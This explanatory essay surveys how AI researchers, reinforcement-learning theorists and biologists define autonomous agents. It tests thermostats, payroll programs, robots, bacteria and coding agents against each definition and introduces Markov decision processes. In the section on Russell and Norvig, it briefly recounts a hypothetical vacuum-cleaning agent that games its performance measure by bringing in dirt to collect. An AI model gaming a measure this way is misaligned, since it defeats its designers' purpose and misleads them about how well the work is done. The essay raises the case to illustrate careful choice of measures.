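# What counts as an autonomous agent: definitions in agent-based AI and reinforcement learning, and what they say about environment and body

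## The sense-and-act loop and five test systems

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses an environment and acts on it toward some goal. Researchers use the word for robots, trading programs and game-playing software, and theoretical biologists use it for living cells. An autonomous agent senses and acts by itself, though people disagree about what "by itself" requires. Many definitions appeared in the 1990s, but none is generally accepted. Some include very simple control devices, while others exclude every existing robot. Nearly all of them start from a loop between a system and its surroundings.

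### The loop

An agent's sensors receive signals from the environment. A decision maker inside the agent uses those signals to choose what to do, and actuators turn the choice into a change in the environment. The sensors then receive different signals from the changed environment.

*Agents and Environments*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's 2023 textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a program that buys toilet paper for a household. Each day the program receives the current price and the number of rolls in stock, and it outputs the number of rolls to order. It might order four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen remain and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days; a dozen if fewer than a dozen remain; and otherwise none. An order raises the stock, so today's choice changes the stock count that the program receives later in the week.

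In this case, the sensors are whatever brings in the price and the stock count, and the actuator is the ordering mechanism. Under a given definition, the environment is whatever is outside the agent that it can sense or affect, which here means the shop, the cupboard and the people using up the paper. The ordering rule is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions based on the agent's current state or its history of observations and actions. The goal is the result that determines whether the actions succeed or fail, here a stocked cupboard at a fair price.

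A command and its effect can come apart. The program may order 12 rolls at $2.10 and receive none, because the shop has run out, the price has moved or the connection has failed. The agent's memory is limited too. The rule above needs 20 days of prices, but at any moment the program has only its current input and whatever it has stored. Poole and Mackworth therefore describe the decision maker, which they call the controller, with two functions:

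*s*ₜ₊₁ = remember(*s*ₜ, *p*ₜ)

*c*ₜ = command(*s*ₜ, *p*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the input at time *t*, *s*ₜ is the stored memory and *c*ₜ is the command. For the toilet-paper program, *s* could be a list of the last 20 prices or a running estimate of the average, which takes less storage and gives slightly different answers. Neither function requires intelligence, and many things fit the scheme. Poole and Mackworth's examples of agents include a person, a worm, a corporation and a lamp.

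Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, call a system situated when it receives input from an environment and can change that environment by acting. Many useful programs lack this sense-and-act loop. The paper gives the example of MYCIN, an early expert system for medical advice. A user typed in the facts of a case and MYCIN returned its recommendation to the user, so it neither sensed the patient nor treated them.

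### Two meanings of autonomy

In software-agent research, autonomy means acting without step-by-step direction. Jennings and colleagues say that an autonomous system should act without direct intervention by humans or other agents, and should control its own actions and internal state. Theoretical biology uses the word in a much more demanding sense, for a system that produces and maintains itself. A living cell, for example, makes its own molecules and membrane, and soon ceases to exist if that activity stops.

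In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) called the two senses behavioral and constitutive autonomy. The behavioral sense is common in robotics, where some writers have stretched it to cover a remotely controlled Mars explorer, while others require a robot to function without any human supervision or instruction. The constitutive sense goes back to theoretical biology in the 1970s. By that standard, no current robot is autonomous, however well it works unsupervised, because its continued existence as a unit does not depend on what it does.

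Both senses come from the Greek words for self (*autos*) and law or norm (*nomos*), but the biologists take these words more literally and want the system to generate both the self and the norm. Froese and colleagues argue that the behavioral sense is so easy to satisfy that it risks becoming empty, and that the constitutive sense, though more precise, applies to little besides organisms. They propose treating the two as separate dimensions, so that a machine can rank high on behavioral autonomy and have no constitutive autonomy. This seems the right approach, and it means that the word "autonomous" alone is uninformative until the speaker says which dimension is meant.

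### Where the question came from

Until the 1980s, according to Jennings and colleagues, AI researchers mostly studied learning, reasoning and vision in isolation and expected that combining them into a whole agent would be straightforward. Then planning programs failed to scale beyond simulated toy worlds, and more researchers turned to complete systems acting in real surroundings. By the 1990s, the term "agent" covered systems ranging from email filters to air-traffic control.

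In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) recount a conversation in which a researcher describes autonomous agents to a friend, who replies that they sound just like computer programs. If receiving any input counts as sensing and producing any output counts as acting, every program is an agent. Franklin and Graesser reviewed ten definitions by other people, found no general agreement, and added their own, which requires, among other things, that a system's actions affect what it senses later.

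Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, had a different need. They wanted a general framework for systems that learn by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Supervised learning, the more familiar kind, uses examples labeled with the right answer, but nobody can label the right move for every situation a robot may meet. The researchers split the problem into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which returns a new situation and a reward after each action. They usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which fixed probabilities link each state and action to what follows. Here "agent" means whatever chooses the actions, and researchers rarely ask whether it deserves the name.

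Biologists came to the subject by asking how acting differs from merely moving. A report from the John Templeton Foundation (2023) opens with a film that the biologist David Rogers made in the late 1950s, in which a human immune cell crawls after a zigzagging bacterium, catches it and engulfs it. The film looks like a hunt, but biology has no widely accepted theory of agency with which to decide whether it is one. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, gives harder cases. Diving off a cliff is an action and falling off it is not, even though gravity dominates both movements nearly all the way down. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in the patient's own body, but we do not count them as the patient's actions.

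In a later paper, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) illustrates the contrast in terms of energy. A whispered word carries about 10⁻⁹ joules and can set millions of people traveling toward another country. Pushing the same bodies there by outside force would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. The comparison shows why a description in terms of pushes and pulls leaves biologists unsatisfied, but it does not define agency, since a finger on a detonator also releases far more energy than it supplies.

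Philosophers already had an account of agency, made with people in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes this standard theory, which explains action by the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions. Most versions take these to be mental representations, which simple organisms may well lack. Anyone who thinks that a bacterium acts must therefore either give up the standard theory or restrict it to one kind of agency.

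### Five test systems

Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition grew out of the examples its author had in mind. Testing every definition on the same examples helps guard against that.

| System | Input | Output | Apparent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Heating on or off | Keep the room near a chosen temperature |
| Payroll program, run once a month | Staff records, hours, pay rates | Payments and payslips | Pay everyone the right amount |
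| Can-collecting robot | Signals from its can detectors, battery charge | Driving, gripping, recharging | Gather cans without running flat |
| Swimming bacterium | Concentrations of chemicals around it | Rotation of its flagella | Reach richer food |
| Coding agent | A user's request, file contents, results of commands | File edits, commands, messages | Finish the requested task |

The thermostat has a simple policy. It heats when the room is below the temperature a person has chosen and stops when the room is above it. Heating warms the room, which changes the next reading. Jennings and colleagues put thermostats at the simple end of a range of process-control systems that extends to the controllers of nuclear reactors.

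Franklin and Graesser use the payroll program as a contrasting case when they examine one published definition after another. Someone starts the program, and it reads the records, issues the payments and stops until it is next run. Its payments do not normally change what it reads the following month. Franklin and Graesser also raise two versions that are harder to classify, one that starts itself on a certain day of the month and one that has a graphical interface and a primitive language for communicating.

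The can-collecting robot is a standard teaching example in reinforcement learning. It roams an office looking for empty soda cans and has an arm, a gripper, an onboard bin and a rechargeable battery. Separate components handle navigation and gripping. Based on the battery's charge, the learning program decides only whether to search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or return to the charger. Searching yields more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so the choice affects the charge level that the program reads next. The designers express the goal as a reward of +1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery dies and a person has to rescue the robot.

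The bacterium swims toward food without being able to steer. *Escherichia coli* has six to eight flagella, thin filaments that it rotates like corkscrews. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and the cell runs in a roughly straight line. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles into a new, roughly random direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports that runs last about one second on average and tumbles a tenth of a second, at speeds of 20 to 60 micrometers a second. The cell is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends while swimming, according to *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil*, so it compares the present concentration with that of a moment ago. If the concentration of an attractive chemical is increasing, the cell tumbles less, and over many runs this bias carries it up the gradient.

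The machinery of bacterial chemotaxis can be divided into the parts of the loop. *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis* distinguishes receptor proteins in the membrane, a protein circuit inside the cell that determines the response, and the motors that turn the flagella.

It is less clear that the bacterium is seeking food. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) review the evidence in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it cannot metabolize and ignores others that it metabolizes extensively, which suggests that stimulation of its receptors, rather than nourishment, drives the swimming. Later experiments found exceptions, such as movement toward oxygen, which does depend on the cell's metabolism.

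A coding agent combines a large language model, a program that generates text, with ordinary software that acts on that text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the company's coding agent might handle a typical request to fix failing tests. The agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, with each result feeding into the model's next decision. The model alone could only reply with text, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the control loop, calls the tools and returns their results to the model.

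It is not obvious which part of this arrangement the word "agent" refers to. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses it for the system that repeatedly calls the model inside an environment, not for the model itself. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) reports that the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can work with different models. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* adds that the agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, rather than the message it sends. Each turn still ends with a message, after which control returns to the user.

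A setting determines how closely a person supervises the work. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. In auto mode, a classifier, a second program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. The user can switch modes with a keystroke, and so can raise or lower the agent's autonomy, in the software sense, in the middle of a job. The agent's memory is also partial. A new session starts without the earlier conversation, although the agent can save notes that load at the next start.

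### Where the definitions part

All five systems take inputs and produce outputs. Definitions of an agent differ in what else they require, and most of the differences concern four questions.

The boundary between agent and environment can be drawn in different places. The can-collecting robot's battery is part of the agent if the agent is the whole robot, but part of the environment if the agent is only the robot's learning program. In the coding agent, the boundary could enclose only the model, the model and its harness, or both of these and the saved notes.

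If an environment is anything that supplies input and accepts output, the payroll program's records are an environment. Some definitions require an environment that changes on its own or responds to what the system does.

Some theorists hold that a system is an agent only if its goal arises from the system itself. A householder chose the thermostat's temperature, engineers chose the robot's rewards, and a user typed the coding agent's request, but nobody assigned the bacterium a goal.

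Writers disagree about whether an agent needs a body. Poole and Mackworth say every agent has one, but they use the word for the agent's sensors and actuators, which can be entirely software. Other writers require an agent to act in the physical world, and some require a body that the agent itself keeps in existence.

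## Definitions from software-agent research

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), gives the broadest definition in wide use. It defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors, the chapter's word for actuators. A person has eyes and ears for sensors and hands and legs for effectors, and a robot has cameras and motors. A software agent's perceptions and actions are both strings of bits.

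The definition does not restrict what counts as an environment, sensing or acting, so it is open to Franklin and Graesser's complaint that every program becomes an agent. The payroll program qualifies if its environment is the staff records and the bank's payment system, reading the hours worked counts as sensing, and issuing a payment counts as acting. Distinguishing agents from programs requires a narrower notion of environment, sensing or acting.

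Russell and Norvig describe the idea of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. A clock, for example, is an inanimate object, but an engineer may also treat it as a very simple agent that perceives nothing and always moves its hands correctly. If its owner flies from California to Australia, the clock will show the wrong time, but this does not count as a failure because the clock cannot perceive the trip. A later edition of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, uses a pocket calculator instead. One could call it an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. The agent view becomes useful when a system has a lot of computing power and its decisions are difficult.

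A designer using the notion of an agent as a tool lists, at least in principle, every sequence of perceptions the system could have and the action it takes after each. The designer then compares this mapping with the one that would do best on some measure of performance. Outside observers choose the measure, and the system need not represent it. A square-root routine, for example, may be accurate to 15 decimal places without storing that standard anywhere. Observers need to choose the measure carefully, as Russell and Norvig show with a vacuum-cleaning agent. If the measure is the amount of dirt collected in an eight-hour shift, a clever agent can score well by bringing in a load of dirt each morning.

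On this account, goals determine how good an agent is, but not whether something is an agent. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, a chapter from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, similarly treats an agent's having goals as a modeling assumption that may or may not be appropriate, and groups agents without goals under the name "nature".

This is a reasonable position for a book about design, because a designer already knows the system's inputs, outputs and purpose. But the fact that somebody could view a thing as an agent doesn't answer the question from Franklin and Graesser's skeptical friend, who wanted to know what distinguishes an agent from a program. It is also of little use to a biologist who asks whether a bacterium acts or merely moves.

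### Conditions that others added

Most other definitions from the 1990s keep the loop of sensing and acting but add further conditions. Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab, in *Artificial life meets entertainment*, defined autonomous agents as computational systems that inhabit "some complex, dynamic environment", sense and act in it autonomously, and in doing so realize goals or tasks "for which they are designed". The definition excludes the bacterium, which is not a computational system in the ordinary sense and which nobody designed. Franklin and Graesser thought it unclear whether Maes had also excluded the payroll program. Its environment is arguably dynamic, since employees join and leave and pay rates change without the program doing anything.

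*Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, an earlier paper by Maes, defines an agent more broadly, as a system that tries to fulfill a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment. This definition doesn't mention design. A goal may be a state to reach, a reward to maximize, or an internal need to keep within a "viability zone". The can-collecting robot has a reward to maximize, and an engineer could also describe its battery charge as a need to keep within bounds. The bacterium may also qualify as an agent, if its swimming serves its needs. Maes calls an agent autonomous if it decides for itself how to relate its sensor data to its motor commands in order to attend to its goals, and adaptive if it gets better at this with experience.

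Maes wanted to distinguish agents from the AI programs of the time. A human operator noticed a problem, described it to the program in symbols, received a symbolic answer and then carried it out. The program handled one problem at a time, and the problem didn't change while it computed. An agent has to work out for itself which problem to deal with next, often with conflicting goals and little time. Maes's emphasis on a changing environment comes from this contrast, and it concerns how difficult an agent's task is as much as what an agent is.

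Brustoloni's 1991 definition, which Franklin and Graesser quote, requires "autonomous, purposeful action in the real world" and a timely response to unannounced events. They read this as excluding all software agents. The definition does not require much intelligence. A thermostat would fit well in Brustoloni's category of "regulation agents", which react to each input as it comes, always have a response, and neither plan nor learn.

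Russell and Norvig thought the distinction between real and artificial environments was unimportant. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in the real world, but the lighting never varies, the parts are all of one kind, and the robot can only accept or reject them. A program that flies a detailed simulation of a Boeing 747 has a much harder task. Whether an environment is real is therefore a poor guide to how demanding it is. Brustoloni's real-world condition needs some other defense, presumably that action in the full sense has to be physical.

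Hayes-Roth (1993), in *Architecture for Adaptive Intelligent Systems*, adds reasoning to the definition. She says that intelligent agents continuously perceive changing conditions, act to affect them, and reason to interpret what they perceive, solve problems and choose actions. Her main example is Guardian, an experimental program for monitoring patients in intensive care, where sensors may record a hundred variables several times a second. While the patient is stable, Guardian can spread its attention over all the data. When it detects a serious problem, it concentrates on the data that help with the diagnosis, and in an emergency it has to react at once.

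It is unclear how much the reasoning condition excludes. Hayes-Roth allows perception to drive action directly in some cases, through "reflex arcs" in her architecture. She also wants the definition to cover agents with extremely limited and stereotyped behavior. Franklin and Graesser note that reflexes fit the definition if one interprets reasoning broadly. But on a broad enough interpretation, the thermostat reasons too, because it determines an action by comparing the room's temperature with the chosen one. A narrow interpretation excludes the thermostat and probably the bacterium.

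### Four properties, and two verdicts on the thermostat

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, repeat a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. They responded by separating a weak notion, which they thought fairly uncontroversial, from a stronger one. In the weak notion, an agent is a hardware or software system with four properties:

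- Autonomy: it acts without direct intervention, the usual sense in software-agent research.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, in some communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, as well as responding to events.

Researchers who use the stronger notion also describe or build their agents in terms of human concepts such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and a few have added emotions. But such descriptions fit almost anything. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow an example from Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes somebody wants it to. The description is consistent with everything the switch does, but it is pointless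 because we know a simpler mechanical explanation. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve the word "agent", in this sense, for systems whose simplest consistent description needs these human concepts.

*From Language to Action* (2025), a review of agents built on language models, still uses the weak notion, assessing them for autonomy, reactivity and proactivity. It counts their ability to reason and plan "when asked" as proactivity, although this falls short of taking the initiative.

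Two of the four properties are less clear than they look, and pro-activeness is one of them. In *Intelligent Agents*, a later textbook chapter, Wooldridge points out that goal-directed behavior is easy to produce, since programmers do it every time they write a procedure. A procedure has a pre-condition, which must be true when it starts, and a post-condition, which is its goal and will be true when it ends. For example, if the staff records are correct when a payroll program starts, everyone's pay will be correct when it ends. This works as long as nothing relevant changes during the run and the reason for running the procedure still holds. If either might change, the system has to pursue its goal while also noticing when the attempt has become hopeless or unnecessary. Wooldridge thinks this balance is hard to get right, and adds that many human managers fail at it too. Pro-activeness therefore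 excludes almost no programs by itself, but requiring reactivity as well excludes most ordinary ones.

The other is social ability. On a loose reading, the version of the payroll program with a primitive communication language might have it. Wooldridge's chapter uses a stricter definition, under which social ability involves negotiating and cooperating with others who have goals of their own, and exchanging data is not enough. This excludes the payroll program, the can-collecting robot, which at most waits for somebody to hand it a can, and any other machine that works well by itself. Social ability seems to have been made a requirement for being an agent at all because these researchers were mostly building systems of many agents.

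Jennings and colleagues later rearranged the list, defining an agent as a computer system that is situated in an environment and capable of flexible autonomous action to meet its design objectives. "Flexible" covers responsiveness, pro-activeness and social ability. Being situated separates an agent from an expert system such as MYCIN, which depended on a user to supply its information and receive its advice. A simple controller such as a thermostat is situated and autonomous, and so is xbiff, a small Unix program that displays an icon when email arrives. Jennings and colleagues count neither as an agent, because neither is flexible.

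Wooldridge wrote that paper with two co-authors, but in his own chapter he counts both the thermostat and xbiff as agents. There he defines an agent as a computer system that is situated in some environment and capable of autonomous action to meet its design objectives, and he deliberately leaves the type of environment open. He requires flexibility only of an *intelligent* agent. The two texts differ only on whether every agent must be flexible or just intelligent ones, not on any fact about thermostats. Much of the argument over whether some device is "really" an agent is a similar disagreement about definitions.

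### Franklin and Graesser's definition, clause by clause

Franklin and Graesser noticed that the published definitions drew on two everyday meanings of "agent". An agent can be someone who acts, or someone who acts in another's place with that person's permission, like an estate agent. An IBM white paper used the second meaning when it described intelligent agents as software that carries out operations on behalf of a user. Since anyone who acts for another also acts, Franklin and Graesser set out to define the first meaning. They looked for what is common to people, most animals, some mobile robots, programs that operate in networks, and the simulated creatures of artificial-life research. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is located in an environment and belongs to it. The system senses its surroundings and, over time, acts on them "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in a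 way that affects what it senses later.

*Situated in an environment and part of it.* Franklin and Graesser suggest describing the environment as a dynamical system. Let *X* be the set of all the states the environment can be in, *E*(*t*) its state at time *t*, and *T* the rule that produces the next state:

*E*(*t* + 1) = *T*(*E*(*t*))

Because the agent is part of the environment, its actions are part of *T*. With a single agent, *T* combines the changes the agent makes with all other changes. For the thermostat, *E* might include the room temperature, the weather outside and whether a door is open.

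*Senses it.* A sensor gives the agent a certain portion of the current state. Formally, what the agent senses is

*S*(*t*) = *π*(*E*(*t*))

where *π* is a projection, an operation that keeps some of the variables in *E* and discards the rest. The thermostat's projection keeps one number, the temperature. The bacterium's keeps the concentrations of a few chemicals at the place where it happens to be. The payroll program passes this clause too, because Franklin and Graesser are willing to say that it senses the world through its input.

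*Acts on it.* An action is whatever the agent contributes to *T*. Heating, driving, rotating a flagellum and issuing a payment all qualify.

An agent continues to act *over time*. The thermostat, the robot and the bacterium do this, but the payroll program runs once and then, in Franklin and Graesser's phrase, "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again.

In the clause "in pursuit of its own agenda", the agenda may consist of drives that evolved, as in animals, or goals that a designer supplied. The bacterium has evolved drives, while the thermostat and the robot have goals from a designer. Franklin and Graesser do not use this clause to rule out the payroll program as an agent.

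An agent must act *so as to affect what it senses later*, which means that its action changes *E* and the projection *π* preserves some of the change. Heating changes the temperature that the thermostat reads. Swimming takes the bacterium to places with different concentrations. Driving brings new cans within the robot's range and drains the battery whose charge it monitors. The payroll program fails this condition because its payments change bank balances, while it normally reads only hours and pay rates.

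The payroll program therefore fails two clauses of the definition. The thermostat satisfies every clause, which surprised Franklin and Graesser a little. They put it at the bottom end of the scale, with one or two senses, a single action and "an absurdly simple control structure", and remark that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. They accept the bacterium as an agent on the same terms. The can-collecting robot is not one of their examples, but nothing in the definition excludes it.

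Since the definition mentions an environment, a system can be an agent in one place and not in another. Franklin and Graesser's example is a robot whose only sensors are visual. In a room without light it is not an agent, because its cameras deliver the same blank signal wherever it goes. It no longer senses its surroundings, and its movements no longer affect its input. If somebody switches on the light, it becomes an agent again, although nothing inside it has changed. The can-collecting robot might still be an agent in the dark. Even if its can detectors stopped working, it would still sense its battery's charge, which falls as it drives, and Franklin and Graesser allow sensing to be internal. A bacterium in a perfectly uniform solution is in a similar position to the robot with only visual sensors. The concentration is the same wherever it swims, so it affects what it senses only by slowly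 eating the food.

A program's task does not determine whether it is an agent either. A spell checker that goes through a finished document when the writer asks is not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program. Even with the same dictionary and the same rules for finding errors, a spell checker that watches the writer type and corrects mistakes as they appear might well be an agent.

### How well the definition holds up

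Franklin and Graesser say that most ordinary programs don't continue over time, don't affect their later input, or both. The other clauses of their definition exclude very little. Almost anything is situated somewhere, and the requirements to sense and act are as easy to meet as they were in Russell and Norvig's definition, though unusual cases such as a clock, which senses nothing, fail them.

The requirement to continue over time excludes few programs by itself. A programmer can wrap the payroll program in a loop that checks the date all day and issues the payments on the 28th. If this version is still not an agent, the reason must be that its output does not affect its later input. The definition therefore relies mainly on the feedback clause to exclude ordinary programs.

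A payroll program can satisfy that clause after a small change. Payroll programs commonly keep a running total of each employee's earnings for the year, because the tax due may depend on it. If the program writes this total into the staff records and reads it again the following month, its output changes its later input. If it also starts itself, it satisfies every clause, so two small changes turn the standard example of a program that is not an agent into an agent under the definition. The definition gives no rule for where the program ends, so one could still count the total as the program's own memory and not part of its environment, even though it sits in the same database as the hours and pay rates.

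The gap may come from an ambiguity in "so as to", which can express a result or a purpose. Franklin and Graesser's explanation of the clause mentions only a result: an agent's current actions may affect its later sensing. The stricter reading, on which the agent acts in order to change what it senses, classifies systems better. A thermostat turns on the heating to raise its own reading, and the next reading shows whether this is working. The payroll program does not pay people in order to increase the running total, and no value of the total would show that it had failed. The stricter reading also seems closer to what Franklin and Graesser intended. However, it requires knowing what an action is for before deciding whether the system is an agent, and biologists are not sure of this for the bacterium, which swims toward some chemicals it cannot use.

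Franklin and Graesser's definition relies on the words "own agenda", but they require very little for an agenda to count as an agent's own. The definition doesn't mention autonomy because they think a system pursuing its own agenda is already autonomous. To test this, they imagine an agent whose only drive is to do whatever a man called George tells him. Because that drive leads him both to consult George and to obey him, they count him as acting autonomously. They admit that he is a borderline case and that such an agent would be useless.

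The George case shows that "own" refers to where the agenda operates, regardless of where it came from. A drive is an agent's own if it is built into the agent and guides its choices. The drive need not be explicitly represented, since an observer may infer it from how the parts of the system affect one another. A thermostat can therefore have its own agenda even though a householder chose the temperature. Read this way, the clause still excludes things that have no consistent tendency, but it does not distinguish a servant from a free agent, and the word "autonomous" adds little to "autonomous agent".

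Other researchers defined "autonomous" so that it adds a further condition to "agent". Luck and d'Inverno proposed a three-level hierarchy in which agents are objects with goals and autonomous agents are agents with motivations. On this scheme, a thermostat could presumably be an agent because it serves its owner's goal, without being an autonomous one. Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behavior. They point out that this is stronger than the usual sense of not being under a human's immediate control. If a manufacturer knew in advance about the owner's trip to Australia and built a clock that moved its hands by six hours on the right day, the clock would behave successfully, but the intelligence would be the manufacturer's. A thermostat with a fixed rule has no autonomy by this measure, however long it runs without supervision.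 The can-collecting robot has some if it learns from experience when to search and when to recharge.

Under this definition, a system can also contain more agents than one expects. Herbert, a mobile robot built by Rodney Brooks, has a layered control system, and each layer senses and acts to perform its own task. Franklin and Graesser conclude that every layer is an agent and that Herbert is a multi-agent system. They say the same of Sumpy, a program that maintains a Unix file system and is also an agent as a whole. Sumpy has separate parts for wandering through the directories, compressing files, backing them up, and putting Sumpy to sleep when the machine is busy.

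Franklin and Graesser conceded most of this in advance. They expected a sharp definition of a fuzzy concept to fail at the edges, and they thought the class it defined was too large to be useful on its own. They intended it as a base to which others could add properties such as learning, mobility or communication, as mathematicians define a general kind of space and then study special kinds. Several of the rival definitions then describe subclasses. Wooldridge and Jennings's agents, for example, are roughly the ones that communicate. This is a sensible way to organize the field, which probably matters more than whether the definition counts one unusual payroll program as an agent.

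### The terms the definitions leave undefined

Barandiaran and colleagues list many of these definitions, including those of Russell and Norvig, Maes, and Franklin and Graesser, and raise a more basic objection that most of them rely on intuitive notions of sensing, perception, action and goal. Such a definition is incomplete because we must know whether something acts before we can tell whether it is an agent, and defining action is as hard as defining agency. The two have to be worked out together, so neither can be used to define the other.

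Many older thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes an electrical contact. Franklin and Graesser's six clauses cannot settle whether the strip senses the temperature or merely bends. The projection *π* does not help, because it only records that one variable depends on the state of the environment, which is also true of the length of a shadow.

Software researchers had run into the same difficulty. In *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings considered defining an agent as something that acts autonomously and rationally, but gave up the idea because a transistor would qualify. They also found it hard to say what an action is. What Gavrilo Princip did in 1914 could be described as pulling a trigger, firing a gun, killing Archduke Ferdinand or starting the First World War, and each description seems fair. Tracing the causes does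 not identify the action either. A person waves because an arm rises, the arm rises because muscles contract, and the muscles contract because neurons fire, with no obvious place to stop.

Wooldridge and Jennings also rejected a proposal to reserve the word "agent" for "high-level" systems, which use symbols and perhaps explicit logical reasoning. This would exclude transistors and thermostats, but it would also exclude Brooks's robots, which did impressive things without symbols or explicit logical reasoning.

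How much the objection matters depends on what the definition is for. An engineer building a can-collecting robot decides which signals count as its input and which commands count as its actions, so philosophical doubts about sensing will not affect the design, and Russell and Norvig's attitude is enough. The objection has much more force against Franklin and Graesser, who offer a test meant to separate agents from other things and apply it to a bacterium, whose inputs and outputs nobody specified.

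The table compares the definitions. Its last column concerns a physical body. Every agent would have a body in Poole and Mackworth's looser sense, which counts software sensors and actuators as one.

| Definition | Sensing | Acting | Goals | Environment | Physical body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Anything one can view as perceiving through sensors | Anything one can view as acting through effectors | Outside the definition; observers choose the performance measure | Any | Not required |
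| Maes, *Artificial life meets entertainment* | Required | Required, and autonomous | Goals or tasks for which somebody designed the agent | Complex and dynamic | Not required |
| Brustoloni | Timely response to unannounced events | Autonomous and purposeful | Implied by "purposeful" | The real world | Required in effect, since software does not count |
| Hayes-Roth | Continuous perception of changing conditions | Usually guided by reasoning, sometimes by reflex | Not stated separately; reasoning solves problems and selects actions | Dynamic | Not required |
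| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Perceives changes and responds in good time | Without direct intervention, and on its own initiative | Goal-directed behavior | Physical world, a user, other agents, the Internet, or a mixture | Not required |
| Jennings and colleagues | Direct sensory input, with no human intermediary | Changes the environment, flexibly and without direct intervention | Design objectives | Any that the system can sense and change | Not required |
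| Franklin and Graesser | Some portion of the environment's current state | Continues over time and affects later sensing | Its own agenda, whether from evolution or from a designer | Any that the agent is part of; the verdict can change with it | Not required |

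## The reinforcement-learning agent

Researchers in reinforcement learning define an agent by its role in a problem. In their classic textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call whatever learns and makes the decisions the "agent" and everything outside it the "environment". This avoids the doubts about what counts as sensing, because whoever sets up the problem chooses the signals.

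### State, action and reward

In Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent and the environment interact in steps, numbered *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the agent receives the environment's state, *S*ₜ, and chooses an action, *A*ₜ. One step later it receives a reward, *R*ₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and a new state, *S*ₜ₊₁. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over the long run. Sutton and Barto suggest that all goals can take this form, but other researchers dispute this.

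The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), and one function describes it completely:

*p*(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*) = Pr{*S*ₜ = *s*′, *R*ₜ = *r* | *S*ₜ₋₁ = *s*, *A*ₜ₋₁ = *a*}

Here *s* is the state the agent is in, *a* is the action it takes, *s*′ is the state that follows and *r* is the reward that comes with it. Pr means "the probability that", and the vertical bar means "given". For the can-collecting robot, *p*(high, −3 | low, search) is the probability that a search begun with a low battery ends in a rescue, which gives a reward of −3 and leaves the battery high. For any given *s* and *a*, the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1.

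Only the current state *s* and action *a* appear to the right of the bar. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. A state that records only "high" or "low" could fail this requirement, because a battery that has lasted through five searches may be more likely to drop to low than a freshly charged one, even if both count as high. The usual remedy is a more detailed state.

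The three signals can represent almost anything. An action may be the voltage on a motor or the decision to have lunch, and some actions only determine what the agent thinks about next. A state may be a sensor reading, a memory, or uncertainty about where an object is. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces a useful chemical. The agent sets target temperatures and stirring rates, and its reward is the rate at which the chemical is produced. The bacteria are part of the environment, though a biologist would probably consider them agents.

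### The can-collecting robot in numbers

The can-collecting robot's learning program distinguishes only two levels of charge, high and low, and has the option to recharge only when the charge is low. Sutton and Barto leave most of the quantities as symbols, but choosing numbers for them lets us work out what the program should do.

| Charge | Choice | What happens | Probability | Expected reward |
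|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | Charge stays high | 0.8 | 2 |
| High | Search | Charge drops to low | 0.2 | 2 |
| High | Wait | Charge stays high | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Search | Charge stays low | 0.6 | 2 |
| Low | Search | Battery runs flat; a person rescues the robot and the charge returns to high | 0.4 | −3 |
| Low | Wait | Charge stays low | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | Charge returns to high | 1 | 0 |

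Since the robot works indefinitely, its total reward could grow without limit. The usual solution is to discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.9, the program maximizes the expected value of *R*₁ + 0.9*R*₂ + 0.81*R*₃ + …, so a can collected ten decisions later counts for about a third as much as one collected now. The value of a state, written *V*, is the expected discounted total reward from that state onward.

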